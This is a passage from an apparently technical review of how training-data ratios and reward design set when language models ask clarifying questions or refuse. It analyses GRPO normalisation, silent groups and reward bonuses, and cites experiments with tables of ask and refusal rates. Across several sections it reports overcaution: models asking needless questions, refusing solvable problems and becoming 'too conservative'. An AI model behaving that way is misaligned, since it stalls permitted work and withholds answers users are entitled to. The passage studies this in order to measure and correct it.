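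The same reasoning applies to parts of a training set. If a developer doubles the number of underspecified email tasks and the model can recognize email tasks, the threshold for asking falls for emails but not for spreadsheets. A training set with one overall ratio can therefore produce several thresholds, one for each group of tasks that look alike to the model.

If questions carry no penalty, *G*꜀ is zero and so is the threshold, whatever the ratio. Even when 99% of the training tasks are fully specified, the model has no reason to avoid asking. The threshold falls below zero if the simulator's replies also help on clear tasks, as they seem to have done in Zhang, Knox and Choi's experiment. Asking then increases the reward on both kinds of task, so adding fully specified tasks just gives the model more tasks on which asking is rewarded.

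### When the model never tries asking

The formula describes where training ends up if the model tries both asking and answering often enough to compare them. But many models rarely ask at first. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on examples drawn from about 1,300 clarification conversations, and it still asked for clarification on none of 1,952 test questions. In one version of the reinforcement learning that followed, they rewarded only the final answer and did not penalize well-formed clarifying questions, so the formula predicts that the model should learn to always ask. After training, it asked for clarification on 8.7% of the ambiguous questions and 3.5% of the clear ones.

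Li and colleagues used groups of five attempts, so a model that asks for clarification once in 1,000 attempts does so in about 5 of every 1,000 groups. When only 16% of the training questions are ambiguous, fewer than one of those five groups, on average, involves an ambiguous question. This suggests that the model has almost no chance to learn that asking helps. Raising the underspecified share gives it more chances, regardless of how the share affects the threshold for asking.

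Showing the model some questions first is more direct. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) describes "Q-priming", a round of supervised fine-tuning on conversations with questions inserted. The model kept asking questions through the reinforcement learning that followed. Without Q-priming, it was slow to learn that asking was useful. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) likewise uses supervised examples to teach a model to ask, then uses GRPO to refine when it asks.

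Khebour and Krishnaswamy used paired runs to compare asking with answering, because runs that followed the model's own choices would mostly have shown the results of answering. Two-thirds of the steps needed no question, so they also resampled the steps until half had more than one item left. This shouldn't have moved the threshold for asking, because their chooser takes the number of remaining items as input and learns a value for each case.

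### How GRPO changes the effective ratio

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division can cancel the reward term in the formula. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when attempts are either right or wrong, the strength of the update depends on how evenly the group splits between the two.

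The same arithmetic holds for any two reward values. If half the attempts in a group get 0.9 and half get 0, the rescaled rewards are 1 and −1. They are also 1 and −1 in a group where half the attempts get 1.0 and half get 0.9. A needless question that lowers the reward by 0.1 then counts as much as a wrong guess that lowers it by 0.9.

Suppose 100 training requests look alike to the model, and 30 of them need a question. Asking every time would gain 30 × 0.9 = 27 and lose 70 × 0.1 = 7, so the model should ask. After the division, 30 requests push it toward asking and 70 push it away with equal force per request, so it learns to proceed. The threshold no longer depends on the factor *G*꜀/*G*ᵤ and is the same as for imitation.

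In practice, attempts at the clear tasks may also fail for unrelated reasons. Those failures then account for most of the standard deviation, and dividing by it makes the 0.1 penalty small again. The threshold then depends on how reliably the model does the rest of the task, which no developer would choose. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out this division, keeps the sizes of the rewards, so its threshold stays closer to the one the formula gives.

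The second departure comes from groups that teach nothing because every attempt earns the same reward. Bay and Yearick call these groups silent. If each attempt earns the higher of two rewards with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts is silent with probability

*p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ.

The chance that a group of eight is silent, meaning that all eight attempts get the same reward, is under 1% when *p* is 50% but 66% when *p* is 5% or 95%. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 math problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be silent.

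Groups from underspecified and fully specified tasks can be silent at different rates, so the mix that trains the model can differ from the one the developer assembled. The table shows this for a half-and-half mix with groups of eight, assuming that questions carry a penalty and that the reward depends only on whether the model asks. The effective share is the underspecified share of the groups that are not silent.

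| How often the model asks (underspecified / fully specified) | Underspecified groups with a signal | Fully specified groups with a signal | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% / 1% | 8% | 8% | 50% |
| 50% / 5% | 99% | 34% | 75% |
| 99% / 50% | 8% | 99% | 7% |
| 99% / 1% | 8% | 8% | 50% |

The effective share shifts toward whichever kind of task the model still handles inconsistently, sometimes asking and sometimes not. This helps correct a model that asks too much, because most of its training then comes from tasks that discourage asking, but only if the reward penalizes questions. Without a penalty, a model that completes the fully specified tasks whether or not it asks gets no training signal from them, and the effective share of underspecified tasks is 100% regardless of the ratio the developer chose.

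Silent groups, in which every attempt earns the same reward, don't necessarily distort the result. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average update is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the model has little left to learn from a task on which its attempts nearly always earn the same reward. The mix changes if the training program discards silent groups and draws replacements, as DAPO does, because the replacements it keeps come mostly from the kind of task with fewer silent groups.

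Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, found this problem when they trained one model on several kinds of reasoning puzzle. Pattern puzzles from the ARC collection produced many more silent groups than logic puzzles did, so the pattern puzzles made up less of the useful training than intended. The researchers corrected this by setting the proportions after discarding the silent groups. Their program draws more tasks from the kinds that often produce silent groups, and it keeps drawing until each kind has its quota or it reaches a limit on redrawing. In the second row of the table, it would have to draw about three fully specified tasks for every underspecified one to restore an even split.

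Ramesh and colleagues also adjusted the weight of each kind of puzzle during training, and the whole method raised accuracy on the weakest kind by 16 to 28 percentage points over ordinary GRPO. They didn't train models to ask questions, but the same method could be applied to fully specified and underspecified tasks instead of puzzles. At the least, a developer should log the effective share during training, since the program already has the rewards needed to calculate it.

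### Estimating the base rate

All of these calculations need a value for π, and the published figures range widely. Some of them measure something else.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Deciding Whether to Ask Clarifying Questions in Large-Scale Spoken Language Understanding*, studied a commercial voice assistant and estimated that about 23% of the requests its software had flagged as ambiguous merited a question. That is the right base rate for a model that sees only flagged requests, but it is far too high for one that sees every request. If the software flagged a tenth of all requests, for example, those meriting a question would be only 2.3% of the total, plus any the software had missed.

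The share of flagged requests that merited a question depended on the reason for the flag. In the test data, it was about 61% for requests that seemed to be cut off ("Turn on the") and 11% for those where the software could not distinguish between two intentions, such as turning something on or off. The labels are indirect, because Kim and colleagues counted a flagged request as needing a question if a separate model classified the user as dissatisfied with the result, based on the conversation. Some of those users may have been dissatisfied for reasons that a question would not have fixed.

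A study of chatbots happened to find nearly the same number. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) had a language model label 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. The model labeled more than 23% of them severely underspecified, meaning that a good answer would be difficult without the missing information. The sample included only English requests of at least three words. Herlihy and colleagues suspect the rate is higher among novices, since many OpenAssistant users had experience with prompting.

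A looser definition gives a much higher figure. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) used a model to label 500 requests from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and the model labeled more than 75% of them underspecified. It was instructed to apply that label to any request that lacked the detail needed for a concrete answer, whether or not the detail mattered much. The two collections have different users, but the definition probably accounts for most of the difference. To set a threshold, a developer needs a count based on the stricter definition, applied with the same rule that decides which training tasks are underspecified.

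How often a current model asks doesn't show how often a question is needed. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions of open-source developers working with coding agents. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The 3% reflects the agent's habits, and the 46% includes ordinary bugs. A developer with such logs could read a random sample of the corrections and count those that a question would have prevented. If one in ten were preventable this way, that would suggest that about 5% of prompts needed a question, not counting those where the agent guessed right or nobody noticed the mistake.

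The most reliable method is to draw a random sample of real requests, with the conversation, files and tools that the model would have, and decide for each whether it needs a question. With 400 requests and a base rate of 16%, chance alone can shift the estimate by about 3.6 percentage points either way. If a language model does the labeling, people should check part of its work, because even a modest error rate inflates a small base rate. The correction is

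π = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Suppose the labeling model flags 23% of requests, and the check shows that it catches 90% of those that need a question but also flags 10% of those that don't. The base rate is then (0.23 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or about 16%.

When the threshold is low, an error in the base rate shifts the threshold by almost the same proportion. If a developer builds the 63% mix for a base rate of 16% and the real rate is 8%, the model starts asking at a probability of about 5% instead of the intended 10%. The base rate can also change after release, as users learn what to tell the model or a company connects it to more records.

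## What happened when researchers changed the ratio

The threshold formula predicts that a model will ask more readily as the share of underspecified tasks rises. In the most thorough experiment on this kind of prediction, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025, *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*) trained four models on five mixes of solvable and unanswerable math problems. The models could refuse to answer but could not ask questions.

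### Math problems with something missing

Song and colleagues started with about 40,000 competition problems and used OpenAI's o3-mini to make some of them unanswerable, for example by deleting a condition, making it vague or introducing a contradiction. The edited problems form SUM, the collection mentioned earlier. In one of them, consecutive positive integers are written on a blackboard and one is erased. The task is to find the erased number from the average of the rest. In the original, the integers begin with 1, and without that detail many answers fit. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37. A model trained partly on SUM identified both the first integer and the number of integers as unknown, and replied "I don't know."

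The researchers replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. Every problem included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The model earned a reward of 1 for correctly answering a solvable problem or replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained it with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt's reward with a predicted reward instead of with the rewards of a group of other attempts, so GRPO's distortions of the ratio don't arise.

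Training without unanswerable problems made the models worse at refusing them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterward. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable reversed this decline for three of the four models. The table shows how often each model refused unanswerable questions after training with 0% and 10% unanswerable problems.

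| Model | Word problems | Competition problems (SUM) | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% |

A 1% share had little effect on any model. Qwen2.5-7B improved slightly when the share rose above 10%, refusing about 95% of the time at a share of 30% and no more often at 50%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't learn to refuse until the share reached 30%, when its refusal rate jumped to about 90%. The next table gives approximate averages over the three unanswerable tests and over five tests of solvable problems.

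| Model | Refusals, 10% share | Refusals, 50% share | Accuracy, 0% share | Accuracy, 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 95% | 55% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Over 80% | Over 80% | 50–53% | 50–53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75% | 98% | 36% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15% | 95% | 49% | 43% |

For the three larger models, raising the share of underspecified tasks to 10% produced most of the refusals. Raising it further to 50% considerably reduced accuracy in two of them.

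### Which solvable problems should suffer

The threshold reasoning also predicts where those losses should fall. Suppose a group of problems look alike to the model, a fraction *p* of them are unanswerable, and the model solves each of the others with probability *s*. Refusing earns *p* on average, and answering earns (1 − *p*)*s*. Refusing is therefore better when

*p*/(1 − *p*) > *s*.

If *p* equals the overall share, then at a 10% share, refusing is worthwhile only on problems the model has less than an 11% chance of solving. At a 30% share, the cutoff is 43%. At 50%, refusing is always at least as good as answering, so a model that couldn't tell the two kinds of problems apart would refuse everything and its accuracy would drop to zero. The models actually lost at most about a third of their correct answers at 50%, so they must have been able to tell most of the problems apart.

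Accuracy should drop most on hard problems, because the model loses little by refusing them. As a rough check, the table compares accuracy on the five tests after training with a 0% share and a 10% share. The tests are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest for these models.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% → 88% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% | 25% → 23% | 24% → 22% |
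| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 90% → 85% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% | 25% → 23% | 23% → 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83% → 79% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% | 11% → 9% | 17% → 19% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 80% → 80% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% | 23% → 22% | 17% → 17% |

The three models that learned to refuse lost 8% to 18% of their correct answers on OlympiadBench, compared with 2% to 6% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems, which agrees with the prediction. Scores on the hardest tests did not fall the most in percentage points, but the fraction of correct answers lost is a fairer measure because a model that solves a quarter of the problems has less to lose than one that solves nine-tenths.

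Other results don't fit this explanation. The two larger Qwen models lost nothing on MATH-500, although it is harder for them than GSM8K, and Llama improved on Minerva. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped five points on GSM8K, which is too much to be chance in a test of 1,320 problems. But a model that solves 90% of those problems should find few that it has less than an 11% chance of solving.

The large drops on AMC 2023 probably have little to do with refusing. The test has only 40 problems, and the biggest drop belongs to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which almost never refused a math problem. Chance could also explain the OlympiadBench losses, since two points is about 13 of 674 problems. The results therefore only partly support the prediction. Accuracy is also an indirect test of it, since a lost point may be a refusal or a wrong answer. A repeat of the experiment could test it more directly by counting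 refusals on solvable problems, sorted by how often the model solved each one beforehand.

### Why the same share can do nothing or far too much

Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy stayed near 49% at a 30% share, which is evidence against one of the two possible explanations for why it needed that share. In that explanation, the model couldn't tell the problems apart and began to refuse only when the share was high enough for refusing to earn more reward than answering. With an average accuracy near 49%, this would happen at a share of about a third, but the model would then have refused solvable problems too, and its accuracy would have fallen.

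The other explanation is that the model hardly ever tried refusing. Each update used one attempt at each of 1,024 problems, so a 10% share meant about 102 unanswerable ones. A model that says "I don't know" once in 1,000 attempts would be rewarded for it about once every ten updates, or 20 times in the 200-update run. A 30% share would triple that. The speed of learning also fits this explanation. The two instruction-tuned models, which are presumably more likely to say "I don't know" when instructed to, often learned to refuse within 50 updates at shares of 10% or more, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150.

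Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that the starting point matters in *To Answer or to Abstain*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, and up to 30% of the training questions were unanswerable. In one set of runs they applied GRPO directly to the original model, and in the other they first trained the model to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model before GRPO. The test questions all had known answers.

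| Unanswerable share | Refused, original model | Correct, original model | Refused, imitation first | Correct, imitation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | 47.2% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| 10% | 6.0% | 48.3% | 0.1% | 54.5% |
| 20% | 29.3% | 42.5% | 0.4% | 55.1% |
| 30% | 52.2% | 30.5% | 1.8% | 55.7% |

At the same 30% share, one model refused more than half of the questions and the other refused almost none. This is probably because the second model had just been trained on thousands of examples of searches that ended in an answer, so its groups of 16 attempts rarely contained a refusal for GRPO to reward.

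The runs from the original model match the threshold reasoning more closely, with refusals rising steeply as the cutoff passes more of the questions. Between the 0% and 30% shares, wrong answers fell by 35 percentage points and correct ones by 17. About a third of the additional refusals therefore replaced an answer that would have been right, compared with nearly half if the model had refused at random.

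Zhang, Fan and colleagues also varied the share of refusals in the supervised fine-tuning examples. When refusals made up 10%, 20% and 30% of the examples, the model refused 10.9%, 13.1% and 10.7% of the test questions. A model that imitates its examples should refuse more as the share rises, so these results are evidence against relying on the formula for supervised training without checking the outcome.

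### How far the refusal results apply to asking

A refusal ends the attempt, so a model that refuses needlessly loses its whole chance of success. If it asks a needless question instead, it can still continue and loses only the penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and the user's reply always turns an unanswerable problem back into the original. Asking then earns *s* − 0.1 whether or not the question was needed, and it beats answering when *p* is above 0.1/*s*. The table compares the two.

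| Chance of solving the complete problem | Refusing pays when *p* is above | Asking pays when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 11% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% |

Refusals should fall mainly on hard problems, where the model had little chance anyway, whereas needless questions should fall mainly on easy ones, where a missing detail would be the only thing keeping the model from a full reward. A developer therefore can't assume that the ratio that worked for refusals will work for questions, or that performance will drop on the same tasks.

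Faulty edits, rather than the ratio itself, may also explain some of the accuracy lost at high shares. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of o3-mini's edits and judged about 13% faulty, but their agreement was only moderate, so the true figure is uncertain. One published example says that the hands of a clock form an angle at 2:15 and then asks, "What is the previous angle?" A reader could reasonably take that as the angle just mentioned and answer 22.5 degrees. If all the faulty edits were still solvable, training rewarded the model for refusing on about 12% of the solvable problems at a 50% share and 1.4% at a 10% share.

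The results on factual questions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all 1,032 questions were unanswerable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of them after training only on math, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned to recognize the limits of its knowledge, but a model that refused every factual question would score 100%.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Persona*, show why models should be tested on both answerable and unanswerable questions. Their models had to answer questions about people using profiles with photographs, text and voice recordings, and to decline if the right person's profile was missing. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B wrongly declined 2.0% of the answerable questions, down from 17.9%, but it also correctly declined only 7.2% of the unanswerable ones, down from 22.6%.

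### Ratio sweeps in which the model asks

Only one published study appears to report how often a model asks questions after training on different shares of underspecified tasks. In *ClarifyCoder*, Wu, Khaku and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, on two kinds of programming problem. The target response was code for ordinary problems and clarifying questions for problems that Google's Gemini had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The share of these altered problems ranged from 20% to 100%.

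| Share of examples with a question as the target | Asked about flawed problems | Asked a good question |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43.35% | 36.90% |
| 100% | 57.41% | 47.67% |

The paper's text compares the 43.35% with a baseline of 36.90%, but its main results give 24.12% for the model before fine-tuning. The 36.90% is the figure for good questions in the 20% run, so it was probably copied into the wrong place. If so, the ask rate rose by about 19 percentage points from no fine-tuning to a 20% share, and by another 14 from 20% to 100%.

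The amount of data changed along with the ratio. The 20% run used 2,191 examples with questions, while the full set contained 29,896. Some of the increase may come from having more examples.

Even at a 100% share, where a model that imitates its examples should have a threshold of zero, DeepSeek Coder proceeded without asking on more than two-fifths of the flawed problems. Zhang, Knox and Choi's base models, by contrast, asked every time after training only on questions. DeepSeek Coder had already been trained to follow instructions and write code, and it evidently kept much of that behavior.

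Wu and colleagues conclude that training only on examples with questions gives the best clarifying behavior. That conclusion rests on the flawed problems alone, because they don't report how often the model asks needless questions about complete problems. Their other results do limit how high that rate could be. The model trained only on questions solved 73.0% of the complete problems, almost the same as the 73.6% it solved before. A reply that only asks a question can't pass a code test, so the model replied this way to at most 27% of them. If the prompt for that test simply told the model to write code, it might ask more often under other prompts.

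The extra questions didn't lead to better programs. After any clarification, the model solved 42.0% of the flawed problems before fine-tuning and 35.3% after fine-tuning. The contrast was sharpest for contradictory problems. The original model asked questions on 1.8% of them and solved 67.1%, while one fine-tuned version asked questions on 48.8% and solved 35.9%. If a developer labeled these problems by outcome, many would count as needing no question. Fine-tuning on questions may also have made the model worse at writing code after it received a reply.

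Questions that clarify nothing can also raise the ask rate. In Khebour and Krishnaswamy's shopping game, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the clear episodes before training, more often than in the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers to put an item in the cart or help with something else.

Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, studied requests that need a tool, such as a weather service or a database. They made several versions of each request. In one, the user gives everything the tool requires. In another, one required value is missing and the model should ask for it. In a third, no available tool can help and the model should say so. They tried several mixes in supervised fine-tuning and got the best overall results with two tool-call examples for every example without a tool call. They don't give figures for the other ratios, so we can't tell how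 sensitive the model is to the ratio.

Their results before and after adding the new examples do include both kinds of mistake. The table shows how often their 8-billion-parameter model chose to ask, from four possible responses.

| Training | Required value missing | Request complete |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tool-use data only | 27.1% | 1.5% |
| With *When2Call* examples, supervised | 70.8% | 10.2% |
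| With *When2Call* examples, preference training | 64.1% | 11.4% |

Most of the supervised model's gain seems to come from asking more readily. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, lowering the original model's threshold until it asked questions on 10.2% of complete requests would have raised its needed-ask rate to about 61%. Better recognition of missing values would account for only the remaining ten points of the gain. If 16% of requests were missing values, about 23% of the original model's questions would be needless at its unchanged threshold, compared with about 43% of the supervised model's.

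On a separate test of whether models call the right tool with the right values, the supervised training lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 62.2% to 57.5% and the smaller model's from 57.9% to 51.7%. Ross and colleagues say the smaller model had become a little too conservative. For preference training, they raised the number of requests where a tool call was correct to 4,500, compared with 3,000 for each of the other two kinds. The larger model's tool-calling score recovered to 62.5%, but its choices about when to ask became slightly worse. Because the training method changed along with the mix, the recovery can't be credited to the new mix alone.

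They found that easy negatives could also do harm. When they paired tools with unrelated requests at random, so that calling a tool was never correct, their smaller model learned to avoid tools too often.

No 2026 experiment appears to vary the share of underspecified tasks and report how often the model asks. He et al. changed the ratio only as a side effect of removing the hard negatives. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to refuse an unanswerable question and then explain what is missing, which is close to asking. It isolates the effect of including unanswerable questions, which is a coarser comparison than testing several ratios. The full method was more accurate on answerable questions than supervised fine-tuning alone, but false refusals rose slightly.

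### Training only on incomplete bug reports

Vijayvargiya and colleagues apparently used only underspecified tasks to train CLARITI, a model that writes questions about software bug reports, since their description of the training data mentions only incomplete reports. To make the data, a language model removed information from real reports, compared each shortened version with the original, and turned the gaps into questions. This produced 3,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning and another 1,000 reports for reinforcement learning.

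After supervised fine-tuning, the model often asked about details that the report already contained, and it reused generic questions instead of asking about the specific bug. It asked an average of only 1.5 questions per report, so the problem was its choice of questions rather than their number. Its questions raised the share of bugs that the coding agent fixed by less than two percentage points.

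Training on complete reports might have reduced these mistakes, but the experiment doesn't show that the lack of complete reports caused them. Each training target listed only the missing information, so the examples already demonstrated not asking about information that was present. Matched pairs, such as the same report with and without its error message, would demonstrate this more directly.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. They gave no reward for a set of questions if more than half asked for information already in the report, and the final model asked more useful questions. In one case, it asked none, while GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't have answered. The researchers suggest that the model asked nothing as a by-product of being penalized for bad questions, rather than because it had decided the report was complete.

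All 250 reports in the main test were also incomplete, so CLARITI's false-ask rate is unknown. The researchers could measure it directly by giving CLARITI the full versions of the same reports, which they already had, and counting its questions.

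## Using the reward to correct an unbalanced mix

A developer can't always choose the ratio. A company's own logs may contain few requests that need a question, while a dataset it buys may contain little else. Discarding tasks to correct the ratio wastes data. Because the ask threshold depends on both the ratio and the reward, the developer can keep all the tasks and change the reward instead, by subtracting reward for every question, adding a bonus for needed ones or adding a penalty for needless ones.

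Suppose 16% of real requests need a clarifying question and the developer wants a threshold of 10%. The table shows rewards that would produce that threshold from two unbalanced training sets, assuming that a finished sales-report task earns 1 and that guesses always fail.

| Change to the reward | 80% of tasks underspecified | 5% of tasks underspecified |
|---|---|---|
| One price for every question | 0.70 | 0.03 |
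| Price of 0.1, plus a penalty for needless questions | Penalty of 2.0 | Not useful |
| Price of 0.1, plus a bonus for needed questions | Not useful | Bonus of 2.4 |

Applying the same penalty to every question is the simplest correction because it doesn't require labels showing which tasks are underspecified. But a penalty of 0.70 cancels most of the reward for a needed question. If the model completes only 60% of the tasks even when it knows the client, asking earns 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 on average, and the model does better to guess and fail. Raising the penalty only for needless questions keeps the penalty for needed ones at 0.1, but the developer has to know which questions are needed, a label that matched pairs already include. These figures assume a training method that preserves reward sizes, which standard GRPO does not.

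### Charging for every question

The penalty for asking a question can vary. *Ask or Answer* (2026), which trains a model to respond to health misinformation, increases the penalty with the number of questions already asked. This discourages long runs of questions, but it does less to prevent a needless question on a complete request, which is usually the first question and so has the smallest penalty. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) bases the reward on what each question achieved. A question that draws out nothing new earns the average value of the questions the model could have asked at that point, minus a penalty for the wasted turn.

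Even with a well-chosen penalty for each question, a model can learn to ask too few. Khebour and Krishnaswamy subtracted 0.1 from the reward per question in their shopping game, where only about 9% of the real training episodes needed more than one. With two items left, a guess earns 0 on average and a second question leads to about 0.9, so the penalty was low enough to make asking worthwhile. Yet one of their five GRPO runs stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the test episodes that needed more.

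### The four-case bonus in CIGAsk

Li and colleagues left three unbalanced datasets unchanged and used the reward to correct for the imbalance. Their method, CIGAsk, adds two terms to an ordinary score for the final answer, one for how useful each question was and one for whether the model should have asked at all.

The first term is an information gain. A frozen copy of the starting model estimates the probability of the right answer twice, with and without the user's reply:

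gain = log P(right answer, given the reply) − log P(right answer, without the reply).

In one example, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers 2018 and 2019. If the reply "as of December 31, 2019" raised the probability of the right figure from 20% to 80%, the gain would be log 4, or about 1.4. A prompted model instead asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user only repeated the request, which would leave the gain near zero, and the model answered wrongly. This gain measures progress toward the answer, whereas the information gain that was a poor guide in the *CLEAT* experiments measured what a reply revealed about the user's goal.

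The second term depends on a label that marks each training question as ambiguous or clear:

| | Model asks | Model proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

Suppose a question looks ambiguous to the model with probability *p*, and write ρ for the 0.3. Asking earns ρ*p* − ρ(1 − *p*) on average, and proceeding earns −ρ*p*. Asking is better when

2*p* − 1 > −*p*, which means *p* > 1/3.

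If the model also earned +0.3 for proceeding on a clear question, the cutoff for asking would be a one-half probability that the question is ambiguous. Leaving out that reward halves the odds of ambiguity at which asking becomes worthwhile, as doubling the number of ambiguous questions would. In PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text, 16% of the training questions are ambiguous, and leaving out the reward has the same effect as raising that share to 28%. A phrase then has to be only about 2.6 times as common in ambiguous questions as in clear ones to justify asking, instead of 5.3 times. The answer score lowers the cutoff further, because asking about an ambiguous question also tends to improve the answer.

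Li and colleagues used the same bonus on their other two datasets. In AbgCoQA, a set of conversations about passages, 22% of the questions are ambiguous, and the bonus again helps the rarer kind. In AmbigNQ, a set of factual questions, 79% are ambiguous, and the bonus weights them as if they made up 88%. A developer who wanted to offset that imbalance would have to give the bonus for not asking for clarification on clear questions, instead of for asking on ambiguous ones.

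The one-third cutoff applies to the reward before normalization. Like standard GRPO, CIGAsk normalizes rewards by each group's standard deviation. This can even out the reward gaps, which are 0.6 on ambiguous questions and 0.3 on clear ones, and push the cutoff back toward one half. Li and colleagues didn't test a symmetric bonus, so their results can't show how much the asymmetry contributed.

CIGAsk also standardizes the information gains across the questions in a group, so it compares each question with the other questions and not with the option of proceeding. If only one of the five attempts includes a question, that question's gain equals the average and has no effect.

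### What the bonus did to needed and needless questions

Li and colleagues ran the training on PACIFIC with and without each term, starting from the fine-tuned model that never asked. The answer score measures word overlap with the right answer.

| Terms added to the answer score | Needed-ask rate | False-ask rate | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Information gain only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
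| Bonus only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

The bonus accounts for most of the asking. It also seems to have taught the model something about which questions are ambiguous. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, if the model trained without the bonus only became more likely to ask, until it asked for clarification on 26% of the clear questions, it would do so on only 58% of the ambiguous ones. The information gain term mostly improved the questions the model asked. When the model asked, its answers scored 0.768 with both terms and 0.700 with the bonus alone.

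A false-ask rate of 26% is high for data in which ambiguous questions are rare. If 16% of the test questions are ambiguous, about 61% of the clarifying questions the full system asked were unnecessary, compared with 53% with the bonus alone. The model received a penalty of 0.3 for each unnecessary question, which was evidently too small to stop it from asking them.

The choice of starting model made a larger difference to needless questions than either term did. Li and colleagues applied the same reward to other models without adjusting it:

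| Starting model | Needed-ask rate | False-ask rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 71.2% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.3% | 3.1% |

At the same 16% share, only about one in six of Gemma's questions would be needless. A developer therefore can't predict a reward's false-ask rate on a new model from how well it worked on another, and has to measure the rate again.

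The size of the bonus had an uneven effect:

| Bonus size | Needed-ask rate | False-ask rate | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| 0.1 | 68.1% | 17.5% | 0.702 |
| 0.3 | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| 0.5 | 78.9% | 18.8% | 0.703 |

Scaling all the cases together doesn't change the one-third cutoff. A larger bonus only gives the cutoff more weight relative to the answer score, which on its own favors asking more freely. Once the bonus is large enough to get the model to start asking, asking should therefore decline slowly as the bonus grows. The ask rates fit this expectation, but the answer scores fall, rise and fall again, with no simple pattern. Each row is a single training run with one random seed. Given what happened to one of Khebour and Krishnaswamy's five runs, that is too little evidence to conclude that 0.3 is the best size, or even that 0.5 is worse. But the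 jump from no bonus to any bonus is too large to dismiss in the same way.

Li and colleagues also tested the trained model on 500 questions each from TriviaQA and NQ Open, neither of which it had trained on. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of the TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of the NQ Open questions, which they take as a sign of restraint. Some of its clarifying questions were sensible, such as asking which year the user meant by "who won oscar for best director this month". But the test doesn't separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. NQ Open comes from the same collection of Google queries as AmbigNQ, where annotators found most questions ambiguous, so the 9.4% rate could equally mean that the model failed to ask about many ambiguous questions.

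The method also depends on its user simulator. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-3B in that role, the needed-ask rate fell to 46.2%. Of eight replies checked from the smaller simulator, only one matched what the user was supposed to want. A good question that gets a wrong reply earns little or no reward, so the model learns to stop asking it.

Comparing the three datasets also can't replace an experiment on ratios, because they differ in subject, size, length of conversation and scoring, and Li and colleagues give separate ask rates only for PACIFIC. The bonus also requires an ambiguity label for every training question. Li and colleagues suggest estimating the label from how much a model's sampled answers disagree, but they haven't tried it.

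### Penalties that depend on what the model asks

A penalty for bad questions might seem to make fully specified tasks unnecessary. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, came close to testing this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only on incomplete requests, which they made by removing details from math and medical questions. A judge model had a list of the missing details and scored every turn:

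| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks about all the missing details | 1.0 |
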